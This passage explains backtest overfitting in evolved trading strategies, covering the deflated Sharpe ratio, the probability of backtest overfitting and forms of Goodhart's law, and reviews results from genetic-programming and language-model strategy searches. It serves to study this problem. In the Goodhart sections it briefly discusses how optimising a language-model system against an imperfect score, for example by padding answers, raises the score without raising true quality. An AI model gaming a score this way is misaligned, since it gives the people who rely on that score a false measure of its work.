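where σₘ² is the variance of merit across candidates and σₑ² is the variance of the error. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, uses this model of merit plus normal noise. With n days of data, the noise in a daily Sharpe ratio has a variance of about 1/n. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is therefore about 1/√years, or 0.45 for five years.

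Suppose true yearly Sharpe ratios average zero across the candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then σₘ² is 0.04, σₑ² is 0.2, and the fraction is one-sixth. The best of 100 independent candidates has an average score of 1.24 and an average merit of 0.21. For the best of 25,000, the averages are 2.00 and 0.33. The longer search finds a better strategy on average, but five-sixths of the increase in score is luck.

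An investor can estimate the fraction from the scores. The scores in this example have a variance of 0.24, of which 0.2 comes from luck and the remaining 0.04 must come from merit. The James-Stein estimator uses this comparison to shrink the winner's score towards the average of all the scores. In Pav's 60,000 simulated searches of different sizes, the shrunken score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the winner's true merit, compared with 0.21 for the raw score. The method needs the losers' scores as well as the winner's, but most published backtests report only the winner's.

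### The best of N worthless strategies

If every candidate has a merit of zero, the winner's score is pure luck. For N independent candidates, its expected value is approximately

SR₀ = σₑ × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 100, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. Multiplying by 0.447 gives 1.13.

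| Worthless strategies tried | Bracket | Best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Best Sharpe ratio, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 25,000 | 4.08 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues warn against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data because, by the formula, the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

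The problem is much worse with short records. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested strategies on 139 days of data after 545 trials. The luck threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 on a yearly basis.

### How many trials did the search make?

The formula assumes independent candidates, but candidates in an evolutionary search share ancestors. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ. Part of each error is then common to all candidates and can't affect which one wins. Only the remaining part, with a standard deviation of σₑ√(1 − ρ), gives the winner an advantage. If ρ is 0.9, selecting the best of 25,000 strategies over five years adds 0.58 to the score, about as much as selecting the best of six independent ones. If all 25,000 were independent, it would add 1.82. The common part may still make every score too high, but a longer search doesn't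 increase it. When correlations were above 0.75 in Pav's simulations, the raw score ranked winners better than any corrected score did.

An experiment with random prices shows the same effect. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015) used 1,000 days of random prices to test 8,800 settings of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. The best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, roughly what the formula predicts for the best of 100 independent strategies, although one experiment gives only a rough estimate. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the effective number of independent trials from the eigenvalues of the settings tried, so that near-copies don't count as separate trials.

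Guided search can have the opposite effect, so even the full trial count can understate how much luck has raised an evolutionary search's winning score. For example, suppose a strategy is a list of 50 bets on 50 coin tosses, scored by how many bets are right. The best of 190 random lists gets about 35 right. A search that starts from one random list, changes one bet at a time and keeps only improvements gets all 50 right after about 190 trials on average. Random lists would need about 10¹⁵ trials to do that. The effect is smaller for real trading rules, which have far less freedom to fit each day separately.

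### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the luck threshold into a test. The usual way to test a Sharpe ratio is to divide it by its standard error and look up the result in the normal distribution. They first subtract what the best of N worthless trials would be expected to score:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1)/√(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

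SR is the observed Sharpe ratio and SR₀ is the luck threshold, both per day, and T is the number of days. The square root in the denominator adjusts the standard error for returns that are not normally distributed, using their skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ (a measure of how common extreme returns are). For normally distributed daily returns, this square root is very close to 1.

A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.9996 if it was the only one tried, because the threshold is then zero. If it was the best of 100, the calculation in yearly terms is (1.5 − 1.13)/0.447 = 0.82, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.79. If it was the best of 25,000, the deflated ratio falls to 0.23. To reach the usual pass mark of 0.95, the strategy would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.87 after 100 trials or 2.56 after 25,000.

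The correction for unusual returns has less effect. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, which might describe a strategy that sells options, it lowers the 0.79 only to 0.76. The formula also doesn't account for a crash that is missing from the data.

Some investors halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting* (2015) calls this a serious mistake, because a proper correction for multiple trials reduces marginal ratios severely and very high ones mildly. For example, subtracting the threshold of 1.13 removes 94% of a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 but only 38% of a Sharpe ratio of 3.

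A common objection is that the test rejects too many strategies. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies reaches the pass mark of 1.87 in only about 0.15% of searches, far below the 5% error rate that 0.95 might suggest. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would be valuable, but it has only a 2.6% chance of reaching 1.87 over five years.

*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) compares two methods of choosing among candidates. Real signals were planted among worthless candidates, using simulated returns based on those of Chinese exchange-traded funds. One method always adopted the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio. The other adopted a candidate only if it passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 for 40 trials.

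| Strength of the real signals (t-statistic) | Highest score: false adoptions | Four tests: runs that adopted anything | Four tests: false adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |

At a strength of 1.5, the simple method adopted a real signal in 81% of runs, while the tests adopted one in 7%. The tests are worth using at that strength only if adopting a false signal is much worse than missing a real one. The tests did make fewer errors than random adoption at the same low rate when signals were weak, but there were almost no errors to prevent with strong signals.

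Zheng also found that the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every planted signal, even at a strength of 4, when it was computed on total returns instead of returns above the market's. The market's daily movements were about three times as large as the strategies' own and obscured them. A researcher would have concluded that the candidates were bad and not noticed that the test had failed.

The formula also treats days as independent, but volatile days come in clusters. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different standard error for that case. Researchers also estimate σₑ in different ways. Gencay uses the spread of the Sharpe ratios in the search. That spread includes real differences in merit, so many terrible candidates raise the threshold. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses the theoretical standard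 error instead.

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 does not mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of working, because that chance also depends on how common good strategies are among those tried. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists a similar confusion about p-values among five common errors.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as how often the strategy that scores best on half of the data ranks in the bottom half of the candidates on the other half. Unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO works with any score and doesn't require a formula for the effect of luck.

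Here are the returns of four strategies in four periods, in per cent:

| Strategy | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 11 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| R | −2 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| S | 0 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

P has the highest total, but only because of one period. To calculate the PBO, divide the periods into two halves in every possible way, pick the strategy with the highest total in one half and find its rank in the other:

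| Chosen on | Winner | Tested on | Rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | P | C, D | 4th |
| A, C | P | B, D | 3rd |
| A, D | P | B, C | 4th |
| B, C | R | A, D | 4th |
| B, D | Q | A, C | 2nd |
| C, D | Q | A, B | 2nd |

The winner finishes in the bottom half in four of the six tests, so the PBO is 67%. Bailey and colleagues recommend using 16 periods, which can be divided in 12,870 ways. The method uses each period equally often to choose the winner and to test it, so the result doesn't depend on which years a researcher held back.

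On the random prices described above, the best rule reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 by luck, and the PBO was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect to the first five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

The PBO depends only on ranks, so a low value doesn't mean that a strategy makes money. The winner can lose its edge and still rank above candidates that did even worse, as happened in one of Gencay's searches with a PBO of 0.01. A high PBO doesn't prove that the strategies are bad, either. If they are all equally good, chance decides the ranking and the PBO will be around 50%. A researcher can lower the PBO by hiding failed trials or adding candidates that are certain to lose. Faulty prices or costs affect both halves of the data, so the PBO can't reveal them.

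Bailey and colleagues say that a guided search, such as an evolutionary one, should contribute only its final result, not its intermediate steps. A run of 50 generations with 500 candidates each therefore supplies one row of the table, and a useful estimate needs well over ten rows. If each run evolved its strategy on the whole history, that strategy has already been fitted to both halves, and the PBO can be far too low. Repeating the evolution separately on each half would avoid this but multiply the computation.

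Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the PBO as the score to be optimised, since the search would then overfit to the PBO.

### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, the winner's merit keeps rising as the search gets longer, although more slowly than its score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether merit keeps rising depends on how common very large errors are (the tails of the error distribution). Huge normal errors are so rare that an extreme score usually reflects some merit as well. When huge errors are more common than huge merits, an extreme score usually comes from a huge error and the candidate's merit is ordinary, so beyond some point selecting for still higher scores is useless.

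It can also be harmful if merit and error are related. For normal variables with a covariance of c, the fraction of a high score that reflects merit becomes

(σₘ² + c)/(σₘ² + σₑ² + 2c),

as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show. If merit varies more than error, the fraction is always positive. In the example with variances of 0.04 and 0.2, a covariance of −0.06 makes it −1/6, so higher scores now indicate worse strategies. This could happen if a backtest flatters bad strategies most, for instance by leaving out the crashes that would ruin them. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the lowest merit. There, selecting for ever higher scores drives merit down to its minimum.

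### The chance of finding an exploit

An exploit is a very large error that affects only a few candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 hits it and the candidates are independent, a search of N candidates finds it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ.

For 25,000 candidates this is about 92%. Suppose any candidate with the exploit is worthless but always wins, and the other candidates are like those in the first example. The table shows how this affects the winner's merit.

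| Candidates | Chance of finding the exploit | Winner's expected merit with no exploit | Winner's expected merit with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 | 92% | 0.33 | 0.03 |

A longer search improves the result up to about 1,000 candidates. After that, the growing chance of an exploit outweighs the gain from testing more candidates. The winning score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

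Once one candidate finds the exploit, selection spreads it quickly. Suppose each parent in a population of 500 is the best of five candidates drawn at random. If a single candidate has the exploit, and crossover and mutation don't destroy it, its expected share of the population is about 1% after one generation, 5% after two, 22% after three, 71% after four and nearly 100% after five. The rest of the search then goes into improving the exploit.

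The rate of one in 10,000 is an illustration, and a designer rarely knows the real rate. Evolution can find an exploit sooner than random sampling if partial versions of the exploit already score well. It can also take longer, or miss the exploit, if the population has settled in a different part of the search space.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

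| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for its error | The best of 25,000 backtests was lucky |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal | Feldt's aircraft brakes applied a force too large for the computer to store |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes or bypasses what linked it to the goal | A fund's own orders move the prices that its backtest took as fixed |
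| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A manager tries 1,000 strategies and shows an investor the best one |

The regressional form is unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact, but it is the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and recommends Bayes' rule, which here leads to the kind of shrinkage that Pav tested. The extremal form is harder to predict because it does not show up among ordinary candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for, a fault that tests in normal weather would not reveal.

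The causal form occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a language model's answers as an example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

Candidates in an evolutionary search have no aims, so the adversarial form requires another party, such as the manager in the table. The forms can also combine, as when the manager's selection makes the regressional problem worse for the investor, who sees one backtest and doesn't know about the other 999.

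### How far can the score and the goal diverge?

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language-model system against an imperfect score: training its weights, generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one, and rewriting its prompt. The second method is similar to one round of selection in an evolutionary search. For all three, the gap is the average score minus the average true quality, on the same scale.

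One result limits how much the gap can grow. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, then

increase in the gap ≤ M√(d/2),

where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from their original distribution. For the best of n outputs, d is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With four outputs this limits the increase to 0.56M. With 20 or more the limit exceeds M, and since an average error can never change by more than M anyway, the guarantee becomes empty. Evolutionary searches usually score thousands of candidates.

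Distance from the starting point is also a poor guide to which method is riskier. In one of Wahi's examples, a system has three equally likely outputs and the score overrates only the second. A method that moves far towards the first output has a smaller worst-case gap than one that moves slightly towards the second. But if one method can produce everything another can, its worst-case gap is at least as large. So in genetic programming, adding operations can never make the worst available exploit milder, though the search may not find that exploit.

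Wahi also works through a system with five possible outputs and two different faulty scores:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score 1 is nearly right for the common outputs and badly wrong for the rare ones. Generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score gives these averages:

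| Outputs generated (n) | Average of score 1 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When n is small, selection finds c, the output that really is best. As n grows, d and then e turn up often enough to win. By n = 100, the result is slightly worse than a single output picked at random.

Score 2 overrates the most common output, so keeping the higher-scoring of even two outputs lowers the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. A short search therefore doesn't protect against an error that affects ordinary candidates. The model is deliberately tiny, and Wahi doesn't offer it as evidence of how often real systems behave like this.

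### When more search still helps

An error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking, so a longer search can only help. The same is true when the evaluator computes exactly what the designer wants, as in some of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve.

When errors are random, the benefit of a longer search depends on how much merit varies relative to luck. In the first example, luck had five times the variance of merit, so going from 100 candidates to 25,000 raised the winner's expected merit from 0.21 to 0.33. Testing the original 100 candidates on 20 years of data instead of five would have achieved about the same, because it reduces σₑ² from 0.2 to 0.05. The winner's expected merit would then be 0.34, even though its average score would be only 0.76.

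## Have evolved trading strategies made money on data they had not seen?

Evolved trading strategies have usually earned much less on new data than on the data used to evolve them, and often less than buying and holding an index. Some have made money on new data, and the strongest evidence comes from currency markets in the 1980s. Results depend on the market, the trading costs, the length of the test and what the fitness function rewarded.

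### American shares

In an early and influential test, Allen and Karjalainen evolved rules for choosing each day whether to hold the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or earn interest on Treasury bills. Each rule was a tree of up to 100 nodes, built from moving averages, recent high and low prices, arithmetic and logic. The rules did not include short selling, which is a way to bet on a fall in prices.

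The fitness function was the rule's return minus the return from buying on the first day and selling on the last, both after costs. With logarithmic returns, which add up from day to day, it simplifies to

fitness = Σ (fₜ − rₜ) + (n − 1) × ln((1 − c)/(1 + c)),

where the sum covers only the days the rule spends out of the market. Here rₜ is the index's return, fₜ is the return on bills, n is the number of times the rule buys and later sells, and c is the cost of each purchase or sale. Days in the market cancel out, because the rule and the buy-and-hold investor earn the same. A rule can therefore win only by staying out when shares do worse than bills. If c is 0.25%, each exit and return has to avoid a relative loss of about 0.5% to pay for itself.

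Each run started with 500 random rules and bred new ones for up to 50 generations, using five years of prices. After every generation, Allen and Karjalainen tested the best rule on the next two years, called the selection period, and saved it if it beat the previous best there. They then tested the saved rule on all the remaining years up to 1995. They made ten runs for each of ten training periods, the first starting in 1929 and the last in 1974. In 11 of the 100 runs no rule beat buy-and-hold in the selection period, which left 89 rules.

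Averaged over the ten training periods, these rules trailed buy-and-hold by 2.05% a year, and only 17 of the 89 beat it. The true gap was probably wider because the index left out dividends, which the rules would have missed on the 43% of days they were out of the market. If dividends were worth 4% a year, the rules missed another 1.7% a year.

Some rules evolved on data from unusual periods, 1929–35 and 1969–75, when shares fell heavily. They got a high fitness score by staying out of the market. In later years they held shares on only about 10% and 8% of days, respectively, and missed most of the growth.

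### How the cost setting changed the rules

Allen and Karjalainen repeated the experiment with lower and higher costs, using the same cost in the fitness function and the test.

| Cost of each purchase or sale | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules saved from 100 runs | 98 | 89 | 73 |
| Trades per year | 18 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Yearly return relative to buy-and-hold | −1.02% | −2.05% | −2.36% |
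| Rules that beat buy-and-hold | 41 | 17 | 7 |
| Index's daily return, days in minus days out | 0.089% | 0.071% | 0.045% |

Lower transaction costs produced rules that traded more and predicted better. Eighteen round trips a year at 0.2% each cost 3.6%, so the rules in the first column beat buy-and-hold by roughly 2.6% a year before costs. They had found a real pattern, but trading on it cost more than the extra return it earned. At a cost of 0.25% per purchase or sale, the same rules would have trailed buy-and-hold by about 6.4% a year.

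Many of the trees were simpler than they looked. One amounted to holding shares whenever the price was above about 98% of its 250-day average. With trading costs of 0.25%, most of the rules that Allen and Karjalainen analysed behaved much like that one. At 0.1%, about half did, and the rest followed trends over days or weeks.

The rules could predict returns mostly because a rise in the index tended to be followed by another small rise. When Allen and Karjalainen delayed each trade by one day, the difference in daily returns between days in the market and days out of it fell from 0.07% to 0.02% for the best rules at the middle transaction cost, and disappeared at the lowest. Pereira's Australian rules lost most of their profit in the same test. Stale prices are one possible reason for both results.

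The rules also tended to hold shares when the market was calm, although the fitness function did not reward this. Their yearly returns had a volatility of 10.0%, against 14.7% for the index. But an investor who always kept 57% of their money in shares and the rest in bills would have had a volatility of about 8.4%.

### Currencies

Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, got much better results with nearly the same method. They evolved 100 rules for each of six exchange rates, using data from 1975–1977 for training and 1978–1980 for selection, and tested them on data from 1981 to October 1995. Each rule always bet on either a rise or a fall. Its fitness was its total return above the overnight interest rate, after costs. They did not subtract a buy-and-hold return, because exchange rates have no dependable upward trend.

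| Exchange rate | Average yearly excess return | Profitable rules out of 100 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 6.05% | 96 | 0.50 |
| Mark/yen | 4.10% | 85 | 0.42 |
| Dollar/yen | 2.34% | 65 | 0.19 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.28% | 85 | 0.18 |
| Dollar/Swiss franc | 1.42% | 84 | 0.11 |
| Pound/Swiss franc | 1.02% | 89 | 0.10 |

Neely and colleagues assumed a trading cost of 0.05% per round trip, which they considered realistic for a large institution. The dollar/mark rules traded only about seven times a year, so the cost would have had to reach about 0.9% to wipe out their profit. The mark/yen rules traded about 30 times a year, and a much lower cost would have wiped out their profit.

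The 100 rules were not independent, so finding that 96 were profitable is weaker evidence than 96 separate successes would be. For most of the period, at least 90% of the dollar/mark rules gave the same signal, so they amount to little more than one strategy tested once. A Sharpe ratio of 0.50 over 14.8 years is 1.9 standard errors above zero, just below the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. For the other five exchange rates, the ratio is 0.4 to 1.6 standard errors above zero.

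Two further checks strengthen the case. Neely and colleagues ran the dollar/mark rules on 400 simulated series of random price changes, and an equal mix of all 100 rules did as well as it had on the real data in only 1.25% of them. They also applied the dollar/mark rules unchanged to the other five rates, where the average return was 3.76% a year, compared with 2.23% for the rules evolved on those rates. Three of the five rates also involve the dollar, though, so their results partly repeat the first test.

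One dollar/mark rule was also clearly overfitted. It had the best score in the selection period but lost 2.73% a year in the test, and was one of only four that lost money. It traded 456 times, while the average was 107. When Neely and colleagues raised the trading cost during the search, the average fell to 76 trades and the number of profitable rules rose to 99. This supports Miles and Smith's choice to search with an unrealistically high cost.

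The profits already showed signs of fading. Neely and colleagues describe the dollar/mark results since 1990 as good, but below those of the 1980s. Two of them later studied trading within the day. *Intraday technical trading in the foreign exchange market* (Neely and Weller, 1999) found no evidence of excess returns from either a genetic program or a linear forecasting model after accounting for realistic costs and trading hours, even though the rules had picked up remarkably stable patterns. This does not show that the profits from rules using daily data had vanished, since trading within the day is different and costs more.

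### Monthly rules with a different fitness function

Becker and Seshadri's *GP-evolved Technical Trading Rules Can Outperform Buy and Hold* also used the S&P 500 but reached the opposite conclusion from Allen and Karjalainen. Becker and Seshadri used monthly prices and replaced the arithmetic with ready-made indicators, such as the rate of change over 12 months. They trained the rules on 1960–1990, tested them on 1991–2002 and charged 0.5% for each purchase or sale. The table shows what $1,000 became on average over ten runs of each design. All designs except the first were meant to improve on a fitness function that rewarded only the portfolio's final value.

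| Design | After training period | After test period | Runs that beat buy-and-hold in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | $17,126 | $2,141 | 2 of 10 |
| Final value, with a penalty for complexity | $11,269 | $2,812 | 6 of 10 |
| Number of good years, with the same penalty | $7,990 | $3,014 | 8 of 10 |
| Separate buying and selling rules, evolved together | $14,521 | $3,142 | 10 of 10 |
| Buy-and-hold | $5,457 | $2,638 | |

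A year counted as good if the rule at least matched both the index and Treasury bills. Counting good years prevents a rule from earning a high score through a single large success. Rewarding only final value gave the best training result and the worst test result, with trees averaging 343 nodes. The complexity penalty cut the average to ten nodes.

The rules that maximised good years earned about 9.6% a year in the test, against 8.4% for buy-and-hold. The omission of dividends cannot explain the gap, because these rules held shares 93% of the time. Even at a dividend yield of 4%, they would have missed only about 0.3% a year compared with buy-and-hold.

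However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Becker and Seshadri report that the advantage is statistically significant, but they compare ten runs over the same 12 years. This suggests that another run would also have done well in those years, but not that the rules would work in other years. The average rule was out of the market for only ten of the 144 months, in about five spells, so its whole advantage came from about five decisions. Becker and Seshadri also compared the designs by their test results, which somewhat inflates the best figure in the table.

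Becker and Seshadri mention a later study of the same index, by Neely, that adjusted evolved rules' returns for risk and still found no advantage over buy-and-hold. Miles and Smith also found no advantage when they evolved rules for individual stocks.

### A search that recorded every trial

Gencay had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, propose 100 complete strategies for trading large American shares. The search was iterative, but it had no population or crossover, so it was not an evolutionary algorithm. It is still useful evidence because it scored many candidates, kept the best and recorded every trial. Researchers who evolve strategies rarely report a full trial count.

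After 102 recorded trials, the winning strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account. The table compares it with the best strategy from a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and with an equal investment in all the shares.

| Strategy | Sharpe, 2017–2021 | Sharpe, 2022–2025 | Total return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
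| Best from Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Buy-and-hold | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40.8% |

The GPT-4.1 strategy had already failed the deflated Sharpe ratio test on data from the first period alone, scoring 0.86 against a pass mark of 0.95.

Gencay also repeated the GPT-4.1 search five times with only 18 trials each. All five winning strategies made money in the test, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe test. All five traded on jumps in volatility and three were nearly identical, so they don't count as five separate successes.

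Four years of results cannot show that these strategies are worthless, either. The best GPT-4.1 strategy had a 95% confidence interval of −0.80 to 1.14 over the test period, a range that covers both useless and excellent performance.

Gencay ran a longer test on 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds, gold and other assets, to find out whether anything could pass. Gencay "certified" a strategy if the confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in 2017–2025 excluded zero. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 (Sharpe ratio 0.85) and an equal mix of all 39 funds (0.71) passed, and both are passive investments. A well-known trend-following strategy gained 55% but failed. A portfolio with random weights gained 23%, so a profit on unseen data does not prove skill. The language model's best strategy lost 21%.

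The certificate shows only that holding these assets earned more than zero over nine good years, not that anyone chose them well.

### QuantaAlpha

*QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from an evolutionary search in which language models write the candidates, which are formulas for ranking Chinese shares. To mutate a candidate, a model looks for the step that did most to lower its score and rewrites that step. For crossover, a model combines ideas from several successful candidates. About 150 accepted formulas feed into a standard forecasting program, which chooses a portfolio of 50 shares.

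Han and colleagues trained on data from 2016–2020, validated on data from 2021, and tested the portfolio on data from 2022–2025. They deducted trading costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the portfolio beat the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, by 4.68% a year after costs.

| Method | Yearly return above the index | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| QuantaAlpha with GPT-5.2 | 4.68% | 11.8% |
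| Small public set of formulas | 4.63% | 22.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network | 6.01% | 14.8% |
| TRA, a neural network | 6.81% | 8.5% |

QuantaAlpha started from the small public set of formulas in the second row. Its search barely raised the return compared with using that set directly, but almost halved the drawdown. TRA did better on both measures without evolving any formulas.

The evidence for the system's forecasts is stronger than the evidence for its profits. In a version that used DeepSeek-V3.2, the information coefficient was positive on 61% of 966 test days, and its average was almost eight standard errors above zero. The profit with GPT-5.2 was about 1.3 standard errors above zero. Han and colleagues also applied the formulas to two other indices without evolving them again, and report cumulative gains over the benchmarks of about 40% on the CSI 500 and 19% on the S&P 500 in four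 years. Those tests cover the same years, and the language models' training data probably covered most of that period.

The 150 formulas are only the ones that survived, so more than 150 were tried. In a longer experiment, Han and colleagues found the best balance of return and risk after 11 or 12 rounds, with about 350 formulas. Further rounds added redundant formulas and made drawdowns worse.

The published figures have also changed a lot. The February 2026 results were a return of 27.75% a year and a drawdown of 7.98%, and they are still quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research. The revised paper's 4.68% is for the same index and language model.

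### EvoQuantLab

*EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest ideas and ingredients, and ordinary genetic programming to evolve the formulas. Each formula's fitness is its worst result across several parts of the development data, minus a penalty for complexity. After each full search, a review checks for signs of overfitting and changes the settings for the next search.

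The headline returns are 18.34% a year on the CSI 500, 21.30% on the S&P 500 and 37.91% on cryptocurrencies. Yang and colleagues scaled these up from much shorter tests:

| Market | Development data | Test in 2026 | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 500 | March 2025 to April 2026 | 6 May to 17 August | 5.31% |
| S&P 500 | March 2025 to April 2026 | 1 May to 14 August | 6.17% |
| Cryptocurrencies | April 2025 to March 2026 | 1 April to 9 June | 7.17% |

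The results for shares leave out fees and slippage, according to the paper's appendix. The cryptocurrency result includes a cost of 0.05% of the value traded, but not the funding payments that holders of some crypto contracts make. The total number of formulas tried is unclear. The final lists contained 12 to 49 formulas per market, but a single round of the cryptocurrency search rejected 240 candidates.

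Yang and colleagues also measured how well development scores predicted test scores. For five systems, including their own, they took the formula with the best development score in each market and tested it unchanged. Eleven of these 15 formulas had made money in development, and all 11 scored lower in the test. EvoQuantLab's formulas kept between 41% and 53% of their Sharpe ratios. When they ran QuantaAlpha on the CSI 500, the Sharpe ratio of its best formula fell from 4.11 in development to −0.08 in the test.

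QuantaAlpha's full portfolio did better in the same comparison. It gained 2.73% on the CSI 500 and 2.20% on the S&P 500, but lost 2.02% on cryptocurrencies. These results come from the developers of a rival system and cover only a few months, so they are a poor guide to which system is better.

### Re-testing published strategies

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues ran wider tests of strategies that others had published. These strategies use language models to decide when to buy and sell, so most of this evidence concerns language-model trading in general, not evolution. According to Gencay, the tests covered two decades and more than 100 assets, and the reported advantages shrank substantially. Li, Kim and colleagues identify survivorship bias, look-ahead bias and repeated testing on the same data as likely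 causes of the original results.

The choice of assets alone can determine the result of such a test. In one table in their paper, FinMem, a language-model trading system, gained 34.6% on one share and lost 18.0%, 48.4% and 22.0% on three others over eight months in 2022 and 2023.

### Why is the record mixed?

One explanation is that markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what traders can learn from past prices, at least after costs. This fits the results for the American share rules and the currency rules for trading within the day, which found real patterns too small to cover trading costs. It does not easily explain the dollar/mark profits. Neely and colleagues found no sign that these profits were a reward for stock-market risk, though they cite research by Kho suggesting that changing risk premiums could explain a substantial part of the profits from simple currency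 rules. Central bank intervention in currency markets might have created opportunities, but the rules also made money in the early 1980s, when the US Federal Reserve rarely intervened.

Markets also change, so a rule can stop working even if its early success was real. The weaker dollar/mark profits after 1990 fit this pattern, as do the results of a set of gold-trading rules that Gencay wrote by hand. The rules gained 34% in 2007–2016 but lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold rose by 257%. Only one trial was recorded, so a long automated search cannot explain the loss.

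When a strategy does worse on new data, the timing of the decline helps to show whether the cause is a changing market or luck in the search. Gains due to luck should disappear as soon as the test begins, whereas the market can change at any time. EvoQuantLab's tests on shares started within a week of the end of the development data, yet its best formulas lost about half their Sharpe ratios. That looks more like luck, although such short tests are noisy.

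Weak tests are a large part of the problem. The table shows how many standard errors several results are above zero, calculated as the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years.

| Strategy | Length of test | Sharpe ratio | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark rules | 14.8 years | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Best from GPT-4.1, 102 trials | 4 years | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Winners of five shorter searches | 4 years | 0.59–0.70 | 1.2–1.4 |
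| QuantaAlpha, relative to the index | 4 years | 0.65 | 1.3 |
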